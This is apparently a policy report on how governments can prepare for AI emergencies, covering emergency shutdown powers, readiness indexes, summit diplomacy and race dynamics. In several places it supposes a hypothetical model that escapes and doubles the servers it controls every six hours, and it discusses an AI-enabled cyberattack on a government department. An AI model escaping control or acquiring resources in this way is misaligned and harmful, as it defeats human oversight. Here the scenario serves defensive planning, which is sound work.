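The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless it approves them, and after 30 days in any case. These powers are close to the narrow, short-lived kind that suits an AI emergency, and ministers could probably use them to make a British data centre switch off a model that was disabling hospitals. The order would be harder to justify if the model had not yet hurt anyone, and ministers could not enforce it against a data centre in Virginia. No government had used these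 powers by the end of the covid pandemic, so nobody knows how a court would treat such an order. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the Act, which is a good opportunity to settle when ministers could use it against an AI system.

American law is similarly uncertain. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities if there is a war or a threat of war, but the actions of an AI model with no foreign government behind it might not qualify as either.

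**Within how many hours?** An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the escaped model doubles the number of servers it controls every six hours. If the government takes *T* hours to stop it, the number of servers grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/6)

The company takes eight hours to notice and report the escape. Officials take ten hours to agree who is in charge and what to do, lawyers take four to draft an order, and cloud companies take two to carry it out. During those 24 hours, the model multiplies its servers by 16. If officials had settled their roles beforehand, which requires no new technology, and needed only two hours to decide, the response would take 16 hours and the model would have about six times as many servers as at the start.

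### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The British government had to use some of its plans when a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Officials detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). The department took a range of online services down as a precaution and confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate.

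AI's role in the attack is uncertain. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, and then said he was confirming it. His office said only that the evidence "suggested" it. The government has not said which agency made the assessment, or whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. It may have good security reasons for not answering these questions publicly after several days, but it may also lack what RAND's players wanted, the ability to trace AI attacks.

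The department's own account is favourable. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a minister said staff had followed "well-rehearsed plans". Self-employed people on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, have to report their earnings every month and could not do so online. The department asked them to come to a jobcentre, or had a case manager phone them, so it could still process their payments.

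The DWP said it was paying people as normal, but some claimants reported missed or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The same report says 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* records that Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, while online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down. An independent reviewer could settle part of the disagreement about payments by checking what share of those due that week arrived on time.

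The fallback seems to have worked fairly well for the most important task, getting money to people. But the attack tested only the easier half of an AI emergency plan.

| Audit question | The attack on the department | A model on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it? | Officials, on Thursday night | Probably a private company |
| Who decides? | The department, which runs the services | Several bodies have a claim |
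| Under which law? | It needs no special power to switch off its own systems | Perhaps emergency regulations that nobody has tested |
| Within how many hours? | Services went offline within about a day | Unknown until someone runs a drill |

Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also asked the department for an expert-led review of lessons for the rest of government. These steps are sensible, though Martin points out that it is unclear how the investigation differs from the usual response to such an attack. The reviewers should also find out how many other departments could serve people by phone and in person for a week.

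The attack also exposed a gap in planned legislation. The 24-hour reporting rule in the government's cyber security bill would apply to essential services such as power companies, but not yet to government services such as the ministry that pays the state pension. The Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment committing ministers to review whether the rule should cover government services too.

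Earlier audits had found that government systems were weak. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *Government cyber resilience* that independent assessors had found significant gaps in 58 critical government IT systems. Departments also had at least 228 outdated systems and didn't know how vulnerable these were. A year later the government admitted it could not meet its target of protecting all its organisations from known weaknesses by 2030. Nobody has shown that any of these weaknesses let the attackers in. But shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre had said that AI-assisted attacks were rising markedly and exploiting known kinds of weakness, which makes a backlog of unfixed ones more dangerous.

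### How readiness indexes work

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. Its economists put existing statistics on a common scale from 0 to 1 and combine them in four areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and links with other economies, and regulation and ethics. In the 2023 figures, Singapore ranked first with 0.80, while the United States scored 0.77 and Britain 0.73.

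These figures give some indication of whether a country could adopt AI and benefit from it, but very little of how it would handle an emergency. The regulation score, for example, measures whether the legal system can adapt to digital business and whether government is generally effective, but not whether anyone has the authority to order a model to be shut down.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index. The 2024 edition ranked 188 governments using 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States came first. Countries gained points for having start-ups worth over $1 billion and for publishing a national AI strategy, even one that nobody carried out. The 2025 edition improved the index by adding resilience as one of six groups, but the index still relies on evidence that outsiders can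 collect for nearly every country.

Averages also hide missing capabilities. The table gives invented scores for two countries. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four scores, penalises a very low score more than the ordinary mean does.

| | Infrastructure | Skills | Innovation | Emergency powers | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
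| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Country A ranks first under one method and second under the other. For everyday adoption of AI, the ordinary mean may be reasonable, because good infrastructure can partly make up for weaker skills. In an emergency, fast broadband can't replace a missing legal power, so the lowest score is more useful than either average.

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, comes closer to what an emergency planner needs because it has separate indicators of vulnerability, coping and adapting for each risk. The data can come from official statistics, outside experts or questionnaires for local officials. Some indicators are rough. For instance, Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to gauge how many cybersecurity professionals a country has.

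In their trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score, because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. They still found specific things to improve, including medical stockpiles, the screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the government's own cybersecurity. Those findings are more useful to a minister than a rank would be. They describe the framework as a preliminary input to planning, which is about right.

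### Whether a high score predicts performance

No major AI crisis has yet tested an index of AI readiness, but covid tested an index of pandemic readiness within months of its publication. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on 140 questions. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. Both then had very high death tolls. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than usual in 2020.

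Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index scores of 36 mostly rich countries with how they handled the first months of covid, and found that the scores did not predict performance. In a *Lancet* study of 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) adjusted for factors such as age and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

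The index's defenders reply that the comparison was unfair. Poor countries often recorded few of their covid deaths, and they have younger populations, whom covid was less likely to kill. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), who included one of the index's creators, instead estimated how many more people died than usual and adjusted for age. On that measure, countries with higher scores generally had lower death rates, though the United States remained a clear exception.

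The creators had also warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and got the lowest possible mark for public confidence in government, but its laboratories and other strengths outweighed these weaknesses in its total score. The separate scores showed more about America's likely problems than its overall rank did.

The defence is fairly convincing for the world as a whole, where money and laboratories save lives, but much less so for comparisons among rich countries, which is what a British or American minister would use an AI index for. Those countries already have most of the resources that indexes count, and differ more in whether leaders act quickly and whether people believe them. An index can help a government notice that it has no stockpile, but a high rank isn't a reason to skip an exercise.

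### A checklist

A government can answer each question below with yes or no, but a yes counts only if an official can produce dated evidence. "In progress" counts as no. Someone from outside the responsible department should check a few of the answers without warning. Adding up the answers would repeat the main weakness of an index, because nine yes answers don't make up for having nobody who can order a shutdown.

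| Question | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|
| Is one named official in charge of the response to an escaped model, with a deputy? | A signed appointment, and a night-time test call that one of them answered |
| Do lawyers know which law would let a minister order a shutdown? | A written opinion and a draft order |
| Can officials reach every major AI developer and cloud company at any hour? | A log of test calls from the past six months |
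| Can they act within a set number of hours? | A timed drill, from the first report to the shutdown of a test system |
| Can they communicate if phones and the internet fail? | The record of a drill without either |
| Can the benefits ministry pay people without its main computers? | Bank records of test payments |
| Has the government practised for two emergencies at once? | An after-action report |
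| Has it fixed what failed in the last exercise? | A second test of each failure |
| Would a trigger for emergency payments work? | A trial run with past data, and a law that already provides the money |
| Has anyone independent seen the full audit? | Their signed conclusions, published with only dangerous details removed |

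## Leading internationally

A government can meet every item on that checklist and still face a crisis caused by a model that someone built, stole or hosted abroad. As Narayan said in October, no country can be "an isolated island" because anyone can download increasingly capable models.

In the earlier invented example, an escaped model doubled its servers every six hours. If those servers are in another country and officials need 12 more hours to find someone there who can order them shut down, the model will have four times as many by then, even if the officials rehearsed well at home.

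A country that wants others to prepare can offer them a meeting, technical standards, testing, warnings, money or an example to copy. A meeting costs little and gets attention, but it is over in two days. Standards last longer and help countries without their own testers judge companies' claims. Testing needs specialists, who are scarce, so AISI could train testers for many countries but would struggle to do their testing for them.

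Warnings may be the most cost-effective help a government can offer other countries. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Reports may have risen because victims got better at recognising AI's role, but other countries' agencies would still want to know which weaknesses the attackers used.

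Countries can also follow each other's example without a treaty. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help.

### What the AI summits produced

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that officials encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. The request was modest, but anyone could see which companies had complied. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits.

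| Summit | Main promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agree to cooperate on frontier risks | Two editions of the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies agree to publish safety policies, and governments agree to link their AI institutes | How many companies published, and what the institutes produced |
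| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries support "inclusive and sustainable" AI | What became of $400 million pledged to a new foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations support wider access to AI | Whether companies release data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

The Seoul promise is the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that four more companies had joined the original 16, and that 12 companies had published a policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline set for the Paris summit. None of the 12 was Chinese, although the Chinese developer Zhipu had signed in Seoul. Publishing a policy also doesn't prove that a company follows it. Even so, the promise had a lasting effect, because California and the EU later made the largest developers' duties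 in this area legally binding.

The Bletchley Park promise on testing before release was vaguer. It didn't specify which models companies would submit or when, and some developers did not keep it.

The list of signatories grew with each summit, but the later declarations dealt less with catastrophic risks. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't address the harder questions of national security. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, but it was voluntary and called for little action. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that a declaration is weak.

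### The institutes and the United Nations

The network that governments agreed to form in Seoul has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

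The network helps institutes that use the same methods compare results and avoid repeating each other's work, but it can't order a company to do anything. In one joint exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. China is not a member, so the network's methods don't reach the institutes that work most closely with Chinese developers.

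The United Nations includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. It must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without covering military uses or telling governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

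The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel's reports are meant to inform these meetings, where governments, companies and civil society discuss the findings but don't negotiate rules. The panel and the dialogues give countries without an AI institute expert advice and a place to respond to it. But a yearly report will often be out of date, and excluding military uses leaves out much of what worries the United States and China about each other.

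### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, at a meeting in Miami in December 2026. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would use the presidency to agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

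On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four guardrails. The table lists the guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office published, with suggested evidence that countries could provide for each.

| Guardrail | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | A timed shutdown of a test system, with foreign observers |
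| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | A shared contact point, and a count of reports every quarter |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A list of models that outsiders tested before release, including any refusals |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Checks on who gets access to the most dangerous biological and hacking abilities |

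The third guardrail could be the most demanding, because independent experts might work inside the AI companies, as Burnham told MPs. The fourth is the hardest to check. Nearly every government supports using AI for medicine, but the United States and China would not agree on who the bad actors are.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) gives some idea of what they might get: sharing information on frontier risks, working together on standards and societal resilience, and exploring staff exchanges and coordinated tests. AISI can share its methods and software fairly freely, but has less freedom to share what it learns about unreleased models, because companies provide access voluntarily and the White House has already tried once to delay that access.

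The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, for governments to discuss there. It began this work in October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which identifies the practices that most urgently need improvement. AISI wrote that best practice could later inform formal standards, but that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

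The British position is a little inconsistent. Officials have threatened AI companies with legislation if they don't give full visibility of new models, Hits Radio reported. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The threat is less convincing if the legislation has to wait for the G20. Britain would also be asking other countries to guarantee independent checks that its own law can't require.

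A narrow British law on access and incident reporting would let other governments see how the second and third guardrails work in practice. One reason to wait for an international agreement is that companies might face conflicting rules if every country legislated separately. A law this narrow would carry little of that risk, and Parliament could amend it after an agreement.

The timetable is another problem. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, which is almost exactly a year after AISI's warning letter. An emergency contact list doesn't need leaders' signatures, so officials could have one working by spring.

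### How the United States, China and the companies responded

Hours before Burnham's speech in September, President Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". His government had already put this view to the G20. Its ministers, meeting in North Carolina that month, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which each country sets its own rules for new technology.

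Every member, including China and Russia, backed this light-touch approach, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency just after members agreed to regulate AI in their own ways. The principles do allow for "engagement in international discussions", which gives Burnham a basis for talks but little more.

The United States reviews frontier models itself, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, so it seems to object to anyone else having control rather than to checks in general. American officials also disagree among themselves. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) describes tension between the Commerce Department and the White House's technology policy office. The United States would be more likely to accept a proposal to compare test results, with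 each country making its own decisions, than a new global regulator. Burnham may have had this in mind when he told MPs that "guardrails" was President Trump's phrase.

China's position is harder to read. It signed the Bletchley declaration and the Carolina Principles, but in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation of its own, possibly based in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart. *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a former Trump official who told POLITICO, before President Xi visited Washington in September, that "there isn't a deal to be had on AI". The official may be right about a broad deal, but an emergency phone line would require much less trust.

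The companies are more willing, partly because common rules could suit them. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for an American-led coalition to set standards, and Canada supported them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum for testing standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired (Ground News' *CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind Call for U.S.-Led AI Coalition*). Burnham said people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told reporters at the North Carolina meeting that governments should regulate actual harm, not "theoretical and hypothetical harm".

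Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis, is a good one. The board has no legal power over banks, but its members review one another's progress, and national regulators can enforce what they agree. A similar board for AI, though, would have few national regulators with the power to act on its standards.

### Whether middle powers can lead

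A *middle power* is a country with some international influence but much less than the United States or China. The case against middle powers leading on AI is that they don't control it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a few American and Chinese companies do most advanced development, and that Britain can't be sure whether it will get access to their models, or on what terms. Britain is unlikely to solve this soon by building its own computing capacity, because some data centres face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection and industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China.

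Other countries have tried to go ahead without them. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries. They want safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed body to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Germany, Canada and Ireland joined, but Britain did not. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". He thought the government was staying close to the United States partly to protect AISI's access to American models. But he thought it could have signed and then offered to broker an agreement with Washington.

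Turobov (2025) offers some support for working through the G20. He examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI never used the language of competition, race or rivalry. However, diplomats usually leave such words out of joint statements, so this finding doesn't show that there was no rivalry.

Earlier treaties are a better test. In the early 1980s Norway, Sweden and Finland pushed for international limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Britain and France, which had large producers, resisted. The United States, the largest producer, came to support strong controls, as did its leading manufacturer, DuPont, which expected to sell substitutes. The result was the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol could not take effect until countries accounting for two thirds of consumption had joined, and it restricted trade with countries that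 stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them switch. The world has since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls.

Canada took a different approach to landmines. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting them back in 14 months to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated. Campaigners and the Red Cross had already turned public opinion against the weapon, and 122 countries signed. The United States, China and Russia never joined, and the countries that stayed out held most of the world's stored mines. The treaty still achieved a good deal, because many of the countries where mines were killing people joined, and members destroyed more than 50 million mines.

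Ireland's part in nuclear policy was smaller but perhaps closer to what Britain can hope for. In 1958, it proposed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the treaty that followed ten years later, because both wanted fewer nuclear rivals.

AI lacks several of the features that helped earlier treaties succeed. Inspectors can count mines and measure chemicals in the air, but a company can copy a model in secret. No substitute offers the benefits of frontier AI without the risks. A treaty like the one on landmines could also omit every country with a leading developer, and would then bind almost nobody who builds the most dangerous systems.

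Middle powers have some leverage over supply and demand. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German optics. The Netherlands and Germany both support the Finnish and Norwegian call. Restricting the supply of those machines would be drastic, and the United States could punish it. As a milder version of the ozone treaty's trade rule, 20 governments could agree that their public services will buy only models that independent experts have tested. Companies would have a reason to comply, and the governments would not need permission from the United States or China.

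This suggests that middle powers can lead on testing methods, incident reports and help for other countries, and can draft proposals for the larger powers to take up. They probably can't slow or stop frontier development unless the United States and China both see a benefit in it.

### Lower-income countries

Many lower-income countries face the same attacks with fewer people to stop them. Some also risk losing work that richer countries now send them. If a British bank replaces its call centre in Manila with AI, the staff won't qualify for British wage insurance, and the Philippine government won't get a share of the bank's savings. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* argues that countries which neither build models nor regulate them effectively stand to gain the most from international standards but are the least able to insist on them.

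Developing countries mostly ask for computing power, training, AI that works in their languages and a say in the rules. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked for a global fund of $3 billion. Actual offers have been smaller. At Bletchley Park, Britain, Canada and other partners announced £80 million for using AI in international development, mainly in Africa. China has offered training, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 UN resolution on helping other countries build AI capacity.

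Most of this money is for using AI rather than preparing for its dangers, though preparation could be cheaper. A bank in Nairobi may run the same software as one in London, so it needs to be warned of a security flaw on the same day and to have someone who can install the fix. Richer countries could pay for a few security specialists in each national cyber agency, and for tests of new models in languages that companies neglect. Kenya, the only African member of the network of institutes, could train testers for its neighbours with outside funding.

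The ozone fund is a good model because poorer countries had an equal share of the votes on how to spend it. By contrast, governments can easily repeat a general commitment every year, such as the one to close digital divides in the Digital Economy Working Group (2025) statement from South Africa's G20 presidency. Soon after South Africa hosted the G20 summit, Trump announced that he would not invite it to the next one, in Miami.

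India could be Britain's most useful partner. At the 2025 G20 summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety by design and transparency (Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit*). His proposal is very close to the Manchester Compact. If Britain presented the plan jointly with India, it would look less like a rich country's project.

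### Keeping an agreement alive

Promises usually change little when nobody can check whether they are kept. Narayan recalled in his October speech that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Four were far too few for thousands of mills, but they could report what they found. The Manchester Compact would benefit from a similarly modest measure, such as a small team that publishes a yearly table of which countries and companies have kept each promise.

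Rival forums are a growing problem. In 2027 Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit, the UN dialogue moves to New York and the G20 meets in Manchester. China has proposed its own organisation, and the AI companies want an American-led coalition. A company that dislikes one forum's rules can endorse another's instead, and a ministry with three AI specialists can't send them to every meeting. Governments could keep the forums separate but agree on a single incident-reporting form that every forum accepts.

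Agreements also have to survive elections. The Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the institutes' network in November 2024. Fifteen months later, under Trump, the United States voted against the UN panel, but it remains in the network. Technical cooperation seems to have lasted better than the political aims around it, perhaps because it gives each government something it can use.

Even a binding treaty can lose members when they feel threatened. Finland, Estonia and Latvia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, and all three signed the call to control frontier AI the following year (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A government that believes its rivals are cheating on an AI agreement might also leave, so members need a way to check one another's compliance before suspicion builds.

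Britain chairs the G20 for only a year, and South Korea is due to take over in 2028. South Korea hosted the summit that produced the companies' safety policies and belongs to the network of institutes, so British officials could ask it now to help write the Compact and to publish the first progress report.

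## What countries gain and risk by moving early

An *early mover* is a country that builds, adopts or prepares for AI before most others. Few countries are early in all three. The United States builds more of the leading models than any other country, but people in France are more likely than Americans to use AI. Britain was among the first to set up a government institute to test frontier models, although American companies own most of the models it tests.

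"Early mover advantage" can therefore refer to three claims, and evidence for one says little about the others.

| Being early to | How it might pay | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Build powerful AI | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so a lead grows | Rivals copy, steal or catch up before the leader can use its lead |
| Adopt AI widely | Firms become more productive sooner and improve with practice | Latecomers buy a better version for less |
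| Prepare for AI and govern it | Other countries want the expertise or copy the rules | Companies and larger countries ignore them |

### Building first

The case for building first is that a lead compounds. If AI takes over AI research, the country with the best models also has the best researchers, who then build still better models. Even if the lead stayed the same length, it would matter more. At the current pace, a six-month lead amounts to half a year of extra progress. If AI made progress ten times faster in both countries, the same lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

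A country that leads in AI still has to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before others catch up. A model might design a better missile defence in a week, but factories could take years to build it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. This did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe, and Soviet spies helped to end the American monopoly early.

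Leads in AI have been shorter. Negele and colleagues estimated that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025, although Europe hosted only about 5% of the world's AI computing power and employed little of the top talent. If companies with such limited resources can stay within a year of the frontier, a rival with more money and chips should stay closer. But followers catch up partly by studying models that the leader has released, so a company that kept its best models for its own research could get further ahead without outsiders noticing.

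Whether a country should race also depends on what it fears most. In the *competition view*, who builds transformative AI matters most, because the winner will make the key decisions about how people use it. Its supporters want to invest heavily, remove obstacles and counter their rivals' progress. In the *caution view*, the race itself is the main danger, because hurried developers may lose control of their systems and the winners may use them to lock in their own power. Its supporters want rivals to build trust, monitor development and leave time for safety research. Many people find both views partly right, but the policies often conflict. For example, a subsidy for faster research may help protect a country from its rivals while adding to the dangers that the caution view warns about.

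An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a country with one rival values being first at 10 points and a catastrophe at −100. If neither country races, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and if there is no catastrophe, the country has a 50% chance of being first. If it races alone, that chance rises to 60% and the risk of catastrophe rises to 7%. If both race, its chance of being first returns to 50% and the risk of catastrophe rises to 9%. The table shows the country's average score under two views of how much second place is worth.

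| Value of coming second | Neither races | It races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a comfortable second place) | 1.7 | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| −20 (the winner dominates it) | −9.8 | −8.9 | −13.6 |

A country that could live comfortably with second place shouldn't race. A country that expects a winning rival to dominate it does slightly better by racing if its rival doesn't. It also does better by racing if its rival does, because staying out would score −14.4. Two countries that both expect this will therefore probably race, and both will end up worse off than if neither had, so an agreement that each side can verify would be valuable to them.

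Beliefs about coming second in the race to AGI also divided the players in Two Moonshots, a RAND game in which China announces a huge AGI programme and an American company claims to have AGI already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

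The games can't show which players were right, and other differences in the opinions players brought may explain some of their advice. It is still worrying that such a large decision could depend on an untested belief about a technology. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a lead would last.

Bad information has fuelled an arms race before. Around 1960, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. Better intelligence about other countries' AI would help under both the competition view and the caution view. Better protection against model theft would help under both views too, because a country that fears theft has less reason to think it can safely slow down.

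### Adopting first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. He disputes the *leading sectors* theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries. A book review from the IMF (2024) traces the theory to historians such as Paul Kennedy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of it as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

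Ding looks instead at *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. These make a country much richer only when ordinary firms reorganise their work around them, which requires many people who can adapt the technology. A country therefore needs a broad supply of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

He supports this with three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's mechanics' institutes held night lectures that helped spread machinery well beyond the cotton mills. In the second, German chemists made many of the famous discoveries, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity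 boom in the 1990s. Japan is the most useful case because the leading sectors theory predicts it should have overtaken the United States.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly admire Ding's book but question how useful it is to governments. Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that the benefits may come decades later, after today's politicians have left office. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to say in advance what makes a training system effective, instead of inferring its effectiveness from a country's success. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people and avoided economic reforms.

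Ding replies that Japan came close. Its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its whole economy at 71%, while China's economy is now at about 65%. He also cites research that uses patents to spot general-purpose technologies early. He adds that politicians can at least avoid harmful policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in America. His reply is good on Japan's size but weaker on its missed reforms, which could explain both its slow growth and its slow adoption of computers. His comparison of a larger group of countries helps, but there have been only a few industrial revolutions to learn from.

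AI may also spread differently from earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether it is unique because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. People had to rewire factories for electricity, but an AI agent may be able to reorganise a firm's software itself, which would make a large supply of engineers less important. If AI also automates research, the country that builds it first could gain much more than the inventors in Ding's cases did. Ding's argument is most convincing if AI remains a tool that many people have to learn to use.

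Participants at a 2025 Federation of American Scientists forum noted that American companies often emphasise breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. They cautioned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI, since the two countries are partly pursuing different goals.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft uses anonymous data from its software to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The Uzbek figure, from late 2025, comes from Kun.uz's *Global AI adoption report places Uzbekistan near bottom* (2026).

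| Place | Share who used AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 63.4% |
| Norway | 48.6% |
| Ireland | 48.4% |
| France | 47.8% |
| United States | 31.3% |
| World | 17.8% |
| Uzbekistan | 6.3% |

The United States ranks 21st in the share of working-age adults who use generative AI, so building the best models doesn't guarantee the widest use. But the measure counts someone who asks one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so the figures can't show whether Americans or Chinese people use AI more.

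The leading countries appear to be pulling ahead, though this depends on how one measures the gap. Between late 2025 and early 2026, AI use rose from 64.0% to 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and from 16.3% to 17.8% worldwide. The gap grew by 4.6 percentage points, but the rate in the Emirates stayed at about 3.9 times the world average. That ratio will eventually have to fall if AI use keeps growing worldwide, because no country can exceed 100%.

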